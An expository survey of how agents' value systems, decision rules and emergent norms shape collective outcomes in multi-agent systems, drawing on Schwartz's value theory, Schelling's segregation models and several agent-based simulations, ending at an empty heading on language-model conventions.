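# How the Values of Individual Agents Shape Collective Outcomes in Multi-Agent Systems

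## Values, norms and collective outcomes

A multi-agent system is a set of autonomous decision-makers, called agents, that act in a shared environment. Agents may be people, simulated people, learning programs or language models. Economists, sociologists and computer scientists all study such systems, and they keep finding that a group often ends up in a state that none of its members aimed for. The members' values help produce that state, but only through several steps, and much can change at each one.

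### The basic terms

An apartment block with one laundry room is a small multi-agent system. Each tenant is an agent who decides alone when to wash and how long to leave clothes in the machine. A *value* is something an agent treats as important across many situations. A tenant who values fairness cares about taking turns in the laundry room and also about how friends split a restaurant bill. Her *value system* consists of her values and their relative importance. For example, fairness may matter more to her than convenience, and convenience more than thrift.

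A *norm* is a standard of behaviour that the agents in a group follow or expect of one another. If the tenants fall into the habit of moving a neighbour's finished washing into a basket, and grumble at anyone who dumps it on the floor, that is an *emergent norm*, because nobody set it as a rule. If the landlord puts up a booking sheet and fines people who ignore it, that is an *imposed norm*. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes values, which are abstract goals, from norms, which usually concern particular actions or situations. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) adds that values belong to individual agents, while norms belong to the system as a whole.

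A *collective outcome* is a property of the whole system rather than of any one member, such as its inequality, its level of cooperation or, in the basement example, the length of the tenants' queue on a Sunday evening. *Emergence* occurs when the members' interactions produce such an outcome without any of them having planned it.

An agent cannot tell from a word like "fairness" alone which of two situations is better. It also needs a *value grounding*, a function that measures how far a given action or state promotes a given value. The grounding varies with context. Montes and colleagues give the example of gender equality, which at work means equal pay and advancement for equal work, and at home means an even division of chores. The grounding also varies between agents in the same context. Osman (2025) points out in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* that researchers have formalised income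 inequality alone through many competing equations, including the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index. Two agents can therefore both put equality first and still disagree about which of two distributions is more equal.

### Schwartz's ten values

Research on agents with different values needs an agreed list of possible values, and the most widely used is Schwartz's. He derived it from three requirements of human life: bodily needs, coordination with others, and the survival of groups. The table gives the ten values in their order around a circle, so the last value is next to the first.

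| Value | What it aims at | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often | Self-transcendence |
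| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |

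Neighbouring values on the circle have similar motives, so one action can often serve both. Working for personal success, for example, serves achievement and usually also brings some authority over others, which serves power. Values on opposite sides conflict. Achievement conflicts with benevolence because time spent on one's own advancement can't be spent helping a colleague, and stimulation conflicts with tradition because seeking novelty wears away old customs. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) compare the arrangement to a colour circle. The motives shade into one another, so researchers can divide the circle wherever suits their purposes. A newer version of the theory divides it into 19 narrower values.

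The circle has held up fairly well in empirical tests. Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, who read 57 one-sentence descriptions of people and rated how similar each person was to themselves. They then used multidimensional scaling to map the values, placing two values close together if people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. With all groups pooled, the 19 values fell in exactly the predicted order. When groups were mapped individually, all 49 matched the pooled map along one of its two axes, but only 40 matched it along the other, where Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly departed from it. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the questionnaire to 9,590 people in China and found that it measured the 19 values consistently.

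People in very different cultures recognise much the same values but rank them differently. Two people from one town may have quite different priorities, yet average rankings are surprisingly similar across countries. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared samples of the general population in 13 nations, schoolteachers in 56 and students in 54. In all three sets, benevolence ranked highest on average, followed by self-direction and universalism, and power ranked last. The main exceptions were the black African samples, which on average put conformity first, as did the students in Fiji and the Philippines. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) reached a similar conclusion from three larger datasets. It found more consensus than disagreement between countries, and took this to refute strong claims that culture determines values.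 Nationality is therefore a weak guide to any one agent's value system, and even a group drawn from a single country contains agents who disagree. Measures that describe whole nations or regions use other dimensions.

Teachers and students ranked the ten values almost identically, but the two groups still differed significantly on eight of them. Teachers, for instance, gave more weight to security and tradition, while students gave more to hedonism and stimulation. Whether such seemingly small differences matter depends on how the agents affect one another.

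### Why individual values do not add up to the outcome

Adding up or averaging the values of individual agents can predict a group's collective outcome when each agent's choice leaves everyone else's situation unchanged. Even if every agent's values are known, this method fails when one agent's move changes what the next agent faces. For example, averaging would predict that a group of mostly tolerant people will live in mostly mixed neighbourhoods. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) uses a model that can be run on a tabletop to show that such a group can end up sharply segregated.

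In Schelling's model, 70 people stand in a line in random order, 35 of them "stars" and 35 "zeros". Each person's neighbours are the four nearest people on each side (fewer near the ends), and everyone wants at least half of their neighbours to be of their own kind. Discontented people take turns from left to right, each moving to the nearest point where half their neighbours would be of their own kind and squeezing in between two others. Nobody tries to guess what the others will do.

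Twenty-six of the 70 are discontented at the start. Here are the first eleven places of Schelling's line, with stars printed as plus signs, over the first four moves:

```
Start          0+000++0+00
After move 1   0000++0++00
After move 2   0000+0+++00
After move 3   00000++++00
After move 4   000000++++0
```

The star in second place has five neighbours, only one of them a star. It moves past six others and stops at the first point where four of its eight neighbours are stars. The next star along has only three stars among its eight neighbours, so it moves in beside the first, and the star that stood next to it follows. These moves leave the zero just to the right of the new cluster with two zeros among its eight neighbours, down from three. When its turn comes, it moves left past all four stars and joins the zeros at the end of the line.

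After two rounds everyone is content, and the line has sorted itself into six solid blocks of between 6 and 16 people. On average, 81.5% of a person's neighbours are now of the same kind, although nobody asked for more than 50%. The preference did not make this result necessary, since if stars and zeros had alternated along the line, everyone would have had exactly half and nobody would have moved. Zhang (2004) describes the mechanism as feedback, in which one person's move affects others and induces them to move in turn. The blocks are emergent, since none of the model's rules refers to blocks.

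Schelling tested how mild a preference for like neighbours could be and still produce separation, using 138 counters of two colours on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns. A counter's neighbours were those on the eight surrounding squares. When counters demanded that at least half their neighbours share their colour, the share of like neighbours rose from about half to 80% or more. In one run, the share of counters with no neighbour of the other colour rose from about 10% to about 40%. When they demanded only about one-third, the separation was slight, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one, or under 60%. Most of the increase in separation comes as the demand rises from roughly 35% to 50%, because three effects compound in that range. A higher demand makes more counters discontented at the outset, sends each of them to a place with more of its own colour, and causes each move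 to unsettle more of the counters that had been content.

A preference for mixture does not always prevent sorting. On the line, if people also want two or three neighbours of the other kind but still refuse to be outnumbered, they compete for places near the edges of their own blocks, and the blocks stay as they are. On the board, Schelling produced mixed patterns by giving the counters both an upper and a lower limit on like neighbours, though the counters then took many more moves to settle.

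Schelling ran his model by hand, and warned that his samples were too small for serious generalisation and that his percentages applied to an artificial board. He left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, but did not claim that either was less powerful than individual choice. The model cannot explain why any actual city is segregated. It does show, as a matter of logic, that strong separation does not prove that people strongly want it.

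A second model in the same article gives a stronger reason not to predict collective outcomes by adding up individual values. Everyone prefers to live in one neighbourhood with fixed boundaries, but each person stays away once the ratio of the other group to their own passes a personal limit. One group is twice as large as the other. Tolerance in both groups is spread evenly, from people who accept nobody from the other group to people who accept being outnumbered five to one. No mixture lasts, because members of the larger group keep arriving until the smaller group leaves. If the less tolerant 60% or so of the larger group become even less tolerant, a stable mixture becomes possible, because those people stay away and their numbers no longer drive the smaller group out. Average tolerance falls but mixing rises, so a forecast based on the average would get the direction of the change wrong.

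### From values to outcomes and back

Each agent's values, each agent's actions and the group's outcome are distinct but easily confused, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the next.

How people act depends partly on how important their values are relative to one another. Schwartz describes an experiment in which 90 participants each divided money between themselves and an unnamed partner. Cooperating meant giving up a little to give the partner as much as possible. Among participants who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated. In every other group, including people who rated both values high, between 35% and 43% did. Predicting cooperation therefore required knowing how participants rated power as well as benevolence. People with the same values may also act differently in different situations. Schelling observed that people who would never send the government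 a donation may vote for a compulsory tax to pay for public goods. A donation changes only what the donor pays, whereas the tax applies to everyone.

Inferring values from outcomes is no more reliable than predicting outcomes from values, because different values can produce similar outcomes. On one of Schelling's boards, every agent required at least half its neighbours to be its own colour. On another, each agent wanted three neighbours of its own colour in the eight surrounding squares and was indifferent to the number of the other colour. The final boards were hard to tell apart. On both, more than three-quarters of all neighbours were of the same colour, and nearly two in five agents had no neighbour of the other colour. Similarly, a long Sunday queue for a shared laundry room does not show that the tenants are selfish or that they like to do their washing on Sundays.

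The link between values and outcomes can be pictured as a loop: values → choices → norms → outcomes → values. An agent's choices depend on its value system and on how it grounds each value. Choices that the same agents repeat can become norms, and a landlord or a legislature can also impose norms from above. Both kinds of norm raise the payoff of some later choices and lower that of others. Choices and norms together produce the collective outcome, which then affects values in two ways. Agents judge the norms by what they bring about, which is the loop that Montes and colleagues describe, and people gradually adapt what they value to their circumstances. A tenant who has spent ten years with the landlord's booking sheet may care more about taking turns than she did when she moved in.

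## How an agent's values become a choice

An agent that values fairness needs a way to turn that value into an action. Most models of value-driven agents divide this task into four steps. The agent first decides what its values mean in the current situation. It then scores each available option on every value, weights the scores by how much each value matters to it, and picks an option. Modellers implement these steps differently, so two simulated agents with identical values can act differently.

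### Scoring and weighing the options

Suppose two café owners, Ana and Ben, must each decide how to divide a year's profit. Under option X, the owner keeps 80% and gives the rest to the manager. Under option Y, the owner keeps 40% and shares the rest equally among the staff. Ana and Ben both care about wealth and fairness, and they ground each value in the same way. The wealth score is the fraction of the profit the owner keeps, so X scores 0.8 and Y scores 0.4. The fairness score rises from 0 to 1 as the division becomes more even. X scores 0.2 and Y scores 0.9.

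A common way to combine such scores is a weighted sum:

```
U(x) = w₁·g₁(x) + w₂·g₂(x) + … + wₙ·gₙ(x)
```

U(x) is the overall score of option x, each g is the grounding of one value, and each w is the weight the agent gives that value. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The agent picks the option with the highest U. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) uses this form because it is simple and easy to interpret.

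Ana puts a weight of 0.7 on wealth and 0.3 on fairness. Option X scores 0.8 on wealth and 0.2 on fairness, so it is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 to her. Ben puts a weight of 0.3 on wealth and 0.7 on fairness.

| Option | Wealth | Fairness | Ana's total (0.7/0.3) | Ben's total (0.3/0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.2 | **0.62** | 0.38 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.55 | **0.75** |

Ana chooses X and Ben chooses Y, though they agree on all the facts and on what both values mean. The choice switches at a weight on wealth of about 0.64, so owners with weights of 0.30 and 0.60 choose the same option, while owners with weights of 0.62 and 0.66 choose different ones. Nobody can infer an owner's weights from a single choice, which is one difficulty for researchers who try to learn value systems from behaviour.

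In a weighted sum, a high score on one value can make up for a low score on another. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. A route through the city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency, which depends on travel time, and −2.0 on sustainability, which depends on fuel. A highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. With weights of 2 and 1, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, so the driver takes the highway even though it is slower and she cares more about efficiency.

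The result also depends on the units. If the driver measured fuel in a unit twice as large, her sustainability scores would halve, the totals would become −4.6 and −4.8, and she would drive through the city. Saying that an agent cares "twice as much" about one value as another therefore means little without specified scales.

Many decisions are sequences of smaller ones. In the driving example, a trip's score is the sum of its road segments' scores, so the driver can apply her weights segment by segment. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) also allow for a discount, which makes promoting a value now count for more than promoting it later. Agents with the same weights may then choose differently if one discounts the future more heavily.

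### Minimums and rankings

A weighted sum lets Ana make up for unfairness with money, but some agents may refuse that trade. Under a *threshold rule*, an agent discards every option that scores below a minimum on any of its values, then compares the rest. If both owners require at least 0.3 on wealth and on fairness, X fails on fairness, and both choose Y because it is the only option left. Their weights still differ but no longer affect the choice, so an observer might wrongly conclude that Ana and Ben have the same values.

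The outcome depends on where the minimum is set. At 0.15, both options pass and the owners disagree again. At 0.5, neither passes because Y scores only 0.4 on wealth, so the owners need a fallback rule.

An agent can also rank its values strictly, picking the option that does best on its most important value and using the next value only to break a tie. Ana would still choose X and Ben would still choose Y, but the driver would now take the city route, because no saving in fuel could make up for the lost time. Predicting what an agent will do therefore requires knowing its decision rule as well as its values.

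### Value trees and water tanks

Under all of these rules, an agent that faces the same options twice will make the same choice both times, but people often don't. Someone who values achievement most may still spend a weekend with her family after a month of overtime. In *Simulations with Values*, Heidari, Jensen and Dignum (2018) designed agents that behave this way and placed them in a simulated fishing village.

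The agents make their values concrete with *value trees*. The root of each tree is one of Schwartz's ten values, the branches are narrower versions of it, and the leaves link to actions. In the village, for example, universalism leads through equality to donating money to the council, while power leads through wealth to donating nothing. Agents may have different trees for the same value. If two people want to protect the environment, one may buy an electric car while the other takes public transport because they think the batteries do more harm than petrol. The same action can serve different values, as when one person plays a sport to win and another plays to keep up a tradition with friends.

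A *water tank* model then determines which value the agent serves next. Each value has a tank, and its level, from 0 to 100, represents how well the agent has satisfied that value lately. The level falls by 5 at every time step and rises when the agent does something that serves the value. The value's importance, also on a scale up to 100, sets the level the agent tries to maintain. The urgency of a value is the shortfall as a percentage of that target:

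```
urgency = 100 × (importance − level) / importance
```

Suppose a villager gives power an importance of 80 and universalism an importance of 30. If her power tank stands at 60 and her universalism tank at 15, the urgencies are 25 and 50. She acts on universalism, the value she cares about less, because she has neglected it more. (One formula in the paper picks the value with the lowest number instead, which contradicts the text around it and appears to be a slip.)

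In this model, more important values also need attention more often, because each action that serves them adds less to their tanks. The amount added is the difference between 100 and the value's importance, multiplied by a factor for the size of the action, which is 1 for choosing a job. A month has four time steps, so every tank loses 20 a month. For this villager, a job that serves power adds 20, which covers one month's loss, while a job that serves universalism adds 70, enough for three and a half months.

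Heidari and colleagues also built Schwartz's circle of values into the agents. Neighbouring values must have similar importance, and the importances of opposite values must add up to roughly 100. With the settings they used, an agent that rates universalism at 70 must rate power between 20 and 40. Once an agent has found its most urgent value, it keeps only the actions that serve that value and chooses among them based on its goals, norms or circumstances.

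The village ran under two settings. In the power-oriented village, power had an importance of 80 and universalism 30. In the universalist village, power had an importance of 20 and universalism 70. Self-direction and tradition stayed at 50 in both. The universalist village almost always filled its fishing jobs, and many villagers donated. This was close to inevitable, since the value trees already listed fishing and donating as ways to serve universalism. Less predictably, the settings also affected other jobs. Fewer people fished in the power-oriented village, so the factory had less fish to process and fewer jobs to offer, and more people went to work outside the village. These villagers cared about self-direction and tradition as much as the universalist villagers did, but their neighbours' choices had left them with different options.

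### Weighing other people's welfare

Many studies of cooperation use a narrower measure of what an agent cares about. *Social value orientation* is the weight an agent puts on other people's welfare relative to its own. Collins, Houghton and Ajmeri (2023), in *Social Value Orientation and Integral Emotions in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the usual way to represent it, known as the ring model. Each orientation is a point on a circle of radius 1. The horizontal coordinate is the weight on the agent's own reward, and the vertical coordinate is the weight on the other person's. A single angle, θ, therefore fixes both weights:

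```
U = cos θ × (own reward) + sin θ × (other's reward)

tan θ = (weight on other's reward) / (weight on own reward)
```

A purely selfish agent has an angle of 0°, an agent that weighs both rewards equally has 45°, and a pure altruist has 90°. Competitive agents, which want the other agent to get less, have negative angles.

Suppose an agent can choose between 10 for itself and 2 for a partner, 7 for each, or 4 for itself and 9 for the partner. An agent with an angle between 0° and about 31° takes the first option, one between 31° and 56° takes the equal split, and one between 56° and 90° takes the third. The agent at 45° chooses the equal split only because it has the largest total. It would value 14 for one of them and nothing for the other just as highly, so an agent that cares about equality for its own sake needs a separate value for it.

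Collins and colleagues tested what happens when agents keep their orientations but follow a different decision rule. They simulated 300 agents, a third of them selfish, a third cooperative and a third altruistic. Random pairs met repeatedly and traded the coloured chips they needed to cross a board and reach a goal. When the agents always followed their orientations, the selfish ones averaged 21.8 points, the cooperative ones 16.5 and the altruists 9.3.

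The researchers then added a simple emotional state. Reaching the goal made an agent more likely to seek an even result in its next game, and missing it made the agent more likely to seek an advantage over its partner. The three averages moved closer together, to 17.2, 15.7 and 14.0. The overall average hardly changed, but inequality, measured as the spread of scores relative to the average, fell by about three-quarters. Collins and colleagues kept the emotions deliberately crude and do not predict that people would behave the same way. Still, the simulation shows that changing the decision rule can change a collective outcome while the agents' underlying orientations stay fixed.

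### Giving values to language-model agents

Because a language-model agent has no explicit value weights to set, a designer can give it values in three other ways. The first is to state them in the agent's instructions, for example by telling it to put fairness before wealth. The second is to supply context that implies them, such as a life story, a record of past decisions or a description of a community's customs. The third is to train the model further on texts or choices that express them. Only training alters the model, so with instructions or context one model can run many agents with different values. With all three methods, the model grounds and weighs the values internally, and only tests can establish whether the agent acts on them.

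An agent that receives no values from its designer will still favour some over others. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading language models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones, on 3,000 scenarios built from requests for advice on Reddit. The models' choices correlated almost perfectly with one another, while correlations among 55 human participants ranged from −0.79 (nearly opposite choices) to 0.98. A simulated society of language-model agents is therefore likely to be much more uniform than a human one unless its designer gives the agents different values. Mixing models from several companies may not add much variety.

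### How well values predict what people do

In very different places, people's values predict their behaviour largely as theory suggests. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* tested the 19 narrower values in Schwartz's newer theory. Eighteen correlated significantly with the behaviours the theory assigns to them, and eleven correlated more strongly with those behaviours than with any others. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (Joyal-Desmarais, 2024) used four datasets covering 176,216 people in 78 countries. People whose values and traits focused on others generally behaved more prosocially and less antisocially, and this pattern varied little between countries. Self-focused values and traits tended to go with more of both kinds of behaviour, though their link to prosocial behaviour varied substantially between countries.

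However, *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (Lee, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier findings on the link between values and behaviour as "usually weak to moderate". A correlation of 0.3 between a value and a behaviour, for example, leaves 91% of the variation in the behaviour unexplained.

Some values predict behaviour better than others. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) found that stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. Norms may explain part of this difference. Most people help their relatives because others expect it, whether or not they rate benevolence highly. People aren't expected to take up skydiving, so that choice may depend more on how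 much they value stimulation.

Lee and colleagues found that a value was more closely related to everyday behaviour among people who rated that value as important. This held even for behaviour under tight practical constraints, such as the share of their spending that went on clothes and shoes. A single correlation for a whole population can therefore understate how far values guide the people most committed to them.

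Much of this research relies on people's own reports of what they do, which may make their behaviour look more consistent with their values than it is. *The Moderating Effect of Cultural Tightness on the Influence of Personal Values* (Elster and Ron, 2025) reports two experiments, with 762 and 564 participants, that induced personal values or social norms and then measured environmental behaviour. The treatments changed people's intentions, but these effects did not carry over to their actual behaviour.

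Values can also fail to predict decisions that people take seriously. The University of Helsinki's *Values influence voting behaviour across Europe, particularly among the highly educated* reports that the relation between values and voting was clearer among graduates, and clearer in Western Europe than in post-communist countries. Personal values were unrelated to voting for a populist party.

A correlation between values and behaviour doesn't show which came first, either. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* (2025) followed pupils over time and found that their values predicted their later behaviour, except that conservation values did not predict later discipline. Behaviour also predicted later values, so part of the correlation probably arises because behaviour affects values.

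### Models in which values alone decide

If values alone decide, every owner with Ana's weights chooses X and every owner with Ben's weights chooses Y. The human evidence suggests that such a model exaggerates the difference between the two groups. A common correction is to let the scores determine the probability of each choice. The logit rule, for example, gives

```
P(X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(X) − U(Y))))
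```

where β represents how strongly the scores govern the choice. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows the rule approaches a strict weighted sum. With β = 5, an owner like Ana chooses X 59% of the time and an owner like Ben 14% of the time. Among 1,000 owners of each kind, the strict rule predicts that 1,000 will choose X, all of them like Ana. The logit rule predicts about 720, roughly 140 of whom are like Ben.

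Large groups can be predictable even when individuals are hard to predict. If each owner departs from her values for reasons of her own, such as poor sleep or an accountant's advice, the departures largely average out, and a modeller who knows the probabilities can forecast the total well. They do not average out when something like a new tax or a custom of sharing profits with staff pushes all the owners in the same direction. They may also fail to average out when one agent's choice changes another's options, as it did in the fishing village.

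Heidari and colleagues believe that values usually play an explicit part only in large decisions, such as moving house or changing jobs, while goals and norms govern most of daily life. By that standard, their use of values in the model is easier to justify when villagers choose a job than when they decide, four times a month, whether to attend a social event.

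## How separate choices become shared norms

If norms govern most of daily life, a model of value-driven agents also has to explain how emergent norms form. Agents act, watch what others do, gain or lose from the result, adjust their behaviour, and come to expect the same behaviour next time. Modellers often count a norm as established once more than 90% of agents do the same thing in the same situation.

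*A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems* (Cordova, Taverner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes conventions from social norms. People follow a convention, such as shaking hands, because it is practical, and they risk little more than mild disapproval if they don't. A social norm carries an obligation, and someone who breaks it can lose their reputation or their place in the group. Conventions can become social norms. Bowing, for example, began as a gesture at the ancient Japanese courts, and many people in Japan would now consider it disrespectful not to bow.

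### Who gives way at a crossroads

*Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) simulates a crossroads without traffic lights or priority signs. When two cars are about to enter the same square of road, each must go or stop. If both go, they crash and each loses 6 points. A car that goes while the other stops gains 5. A car that stops loses 1 point after one step of waiting, and more as the delay grows, up to 6.

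For each situation, a car keeps one score for going and another for stopping. Both start at 0, and the car updates the score of whichever action it has just tried:

```
new score = 0.8 × old score + 0.2 × latest payoff
```

At first the cars choose mostly at random. As a situation recurs, they increasingly take the action with the higher score. They also pass their scores to new cars travelling in the same direction, so what they have learned remains available after any one car is gone.

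Suppose an eastbound car goes while a northbound car stops. The eastbound car's score for going rises to 1, then falls to −0.4 if both cars go at the next meeting. If the eastbound car has also stopped once, with a penalty of 1, its score for stopping is −0.2, so it now prefers to stop.

With these payoffs and a one-step wait, going is the better choice only if more than about 45% of the cars on the other road stop. Each eastbound car that learns to stop makes going safer for northbound cars, and each northbound car that learns to go makes going more dangerous for eastbound cars. A small early difference between the roads can grow into a norm. With equal traffic on both, north–south cars ended up going first in 508 of 1,000 runs and east–west cars in the other 492. The cars and their payoffs were the same in every run, so chance alone determined which norm emerged.

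When the north–south road carried 30% more traffic, the east–west cars learned to stop, which kept the average delay down. Mashayekhi and colleagues then reversed the traffic, and the cars replaced the norm with its opposite. This took about 6,000 steps, compared with about 25,000 for the first norm.

So far the drivers care only about their own delays and crashes. The researchers added guilt to give them some concern for others. A driver with priority compares the other driver's accumulated cost with its own. If the gap exceeds 4 points, the driver with priority subtracts half of the excess from its score for going, and after enough deductions it gives way. Guilt cut the number of cars with the longest delay, six steps, from 650 to 425, while the number that waited four steps rose from 1,917 to 2,117. The researchers switched guilt on only after the traffic had settled, because strong guilt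 from the start might have stopped any norm from forming.

Guilt affects how an agent responds to the harm it causes. Values can also affect what an agent does before any norm exists, which behaviour it rewards or punishes in others, and how much it minds being punished.

Norms also depend on who meets whom. Cordova and colleagues report that norms spread faster through networks in which few steps separate any two agents. Groups whose members all know one another establish local norms easily because everyone can see and punish a breach. Norms pass between such groups through shared members and casual acquaintances. A society of close-knit groups with few links between them may therefore keep several rival norms, even if all its members share the same values.

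### Values and norms in the ultimatum game

People, too, learn from rewards, so a regularity in their behaviour might reflect learning, norms or values. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, tried to separate these with the ultimatum game. A proposer demands part of a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. The researchers used 5,950 demands and replies from five earlier studies and set the sum at 1,000. In the first round, people demanded 562 on average and accepted 81% of the demands.

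The researchers compared these players with four models:

- *Money-maximisers* learn by trial and error. They try different portions of the sum and become likelier to repeat those that have earned them the most.
- *Value agents* weigh wealth against fairness. Wealth rises with the agent's share, and fairness peaks at an equal split. A responder counts a rejection as perfectly fair but worth no money.
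- *Norm agents* do what they think the other side expects. A responder accepts any demand up to the average of those it has seen. A proposer looks at the lowest demand that responders have rejected and the highest that they have accepted, and demands the midpoint.
- *Mixed populations* contain some agents that always follow their values and others that always follow norms.

Mercuur and colleagues gave their value agents a formula that heavily penalizes a very low score on either wealth or fairness. This produced demands that resembled people's, because the best demand rises gradually as wealth becomes more important. The weighted sum from the café example would not work here, because a proposer using it would demand exactly 500 or, if wealth mattered more than twice as much as fairness, the whole 1,000.

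To reproduce first-round behaviour, the researchers let each model run until it settled. The table shows the results for people and the three unmixed models, with 95% confidence intervals for the human averages.

| | Average demand | Spread of demands (standard deviation) | Demands accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 562 (547–576) | 129 | 81% (76–85%) |
| Money-maximisers | 551 | 259 | 60% |
| Value agents | 561 | 104 | 82% |
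| Norm agents | 494 | 178 | 50% |

Value agents matched people on both average demand and acceptance rate. Mixed populations did too, provided they contained very few norm agents. The money-maximisers made human-like demands only because responders rejected so many of their demands. Norm agents accepted half of all demands because they rejected any demand above the average, and about half were above it. With other starting points, norm agents' demands could fall within the human range, but their acceptance rate never did.

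The value agents' success is weaker evidence than it looks. Mercuur and colleagues tried about 80,000 combinations of two settings, the average priority of wealth over fairness and how much it varied between agents, and kept the one closest to the human data. A close fit is not surprising with two settings to adjust and two averages to match. In the best-fitting combination, the average agent cares more about fairness than about wealth. Measuring real players' values separately would show whether the same is true of them.

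The models differed more over ten rounds. People's demands rose slowly, while their acceptance rate dipped and then recovered. When norm agents started from people's first-round behaviour, their average demand stayed within the human range in almost every round, but their acceptance rate dropped to about half. Value agents never changed their behaviour. A mixed population with a limited number of norm agents, such as 10 out of 32, stayed within the human range on both measures in most rounds. Across the two tests, the mixed population therefore fell within that range most often.

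The clearest failure was that no mixture reproduced the rise in responders' acceptance after the fifth round. The money-maximisers did not match the human averages, but with some settings they reproduced the later ups and downs. Responders may have been learning about payoffs in a way that neither the value agents nor the norm agents could.

Mercuur and colleagues conclude that values are the static component of behaviour, which keeps an agent steady, and that norms are the dynamic component, which lets it change. Their experiment could hardly have shown otherwise, because their value agents could not learn and their norm agents had to update their expectations as they played. The results suggest that, over ten rounds, a mixture of fixed and adjusting agents resembles people better than either kind alone. But the adjusting part need not be a norm. The villagers with water tanks changed their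 behaviour from week to week while their values stayed the same, and the money-maximisers changed their behaviour without any norm. A fair test would include agents whose values can change and agents whose norms can stay fixed, and compare how well each version matches human behaviour.

### Anger, hints and explanations

The norm agents in the ultimatum game had to guess what others expected of them, but in other simulations agents show their approval or disapproval. *Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021) models 400 agents who queue for food at a shop and die if they go without it for too long. In one version, agents who see somebody jump the queue respond with anger or disdain, and the offender feels shame or guilt. These agents kept to the queue 99% of the time, and the norm took hold after about 100 steps. When agents rewarded and punished one another without emotions, they kept to the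 queue 88% of the time, and the norm took hold after about 1,500 steps.

The slower learning led to more deaths. On average, 169 agents died in the society without emotions, because queue-jumpers took advantage of those who had already learned to wait. In the emotional society 54 died, about as many as in a society whose agents always obeyed the norm. Emotional agents waited longer, nine steps compared with fewer than three, but queues in the society without emotions were short partly because so many agents died. Emotions may not explain the whole difference, because the emotional agents also considered what would happen if they broke the norm, and the agents they outperformed did not.

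*Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) compares milder forms of disapproval in a simulated epidemic with 100 agents. Healthy agents object when visibly ill ones go out. They can force an offender into quarantine, warn it that quarantine may follow, show an emotion, or hint at disapproval by acting coldly. In the four simulated societies where agents communicated, they did so equally often.

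| Ways of objecting | Infected agents who stayed at home | Agents vaccinated | Agents who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 82% | 41% |
| Quarantine only | 96% | 37% | 20% |
| Quarantine and warnings | 95% | 35% | 21% |
| Quarantine and emotions | 95% | 33% | 29% |
| Quarantine and hints | 99% | 94% | 2% |

Staying at home when ill became a norm in every society that communicated. Only the society with hints also developed a norm of vaccination, which nobody had imposed. In the model, a hint affects the offender at once, as an emotion does, and signals a possible punishment, as a warning does. Gentleness alone can't explain the advantage of hints, because emotions or warnings on their own did no better than quarantine. The advantage probably came from combining the two. Tzeng and colleagues assumed that agents are always honest and understand one another. This may make hints look more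 effective than they are, since a cold look is easier to misread than a warning.

In both simulations, everyone disapproves of the same behaviour. In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh studied 200 agents that differ in what they disapprove of. Half care only about health and half only about freedom. They meet in places such as offices, parties and a hospital, choose whether to wear a mask, and explain their choice. An observer accepts the explanation if it would have made the same choice given the same information. Otherwise, it responds negatively.

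Agents in one society explained themselves by sharing everything they knew. Agents in a second shared the full rule behind their decision, and agents in a third left out private details unrelated to the values of the two agents present. In *Understanding the Interplay of Social Signals and Values in Norm Emergence*, Tzeng justifies this selectivity by noting that explanations that ignore individual differences can overload listeners and expose private information.

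Observers accepted 60% of the selective explanations and 58% of the others. The average payoff, on a scale from −3 to 3, was 0.70 with selective explanations, 0.62 with full rules and 0.59 when agents shared everything. The differences were consistent across runs but small, and they may reflect compliance more than persuasion. Agents who gave selective explanations met more disapproval at first, and then learned to act against their own goals. Only these agents developed a norm of wearing a mask with colleagues at the office even when they preferred not to. Agents in the simulation could also see one another's values, which people usually have to guess.

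### Conventions among language-model agents

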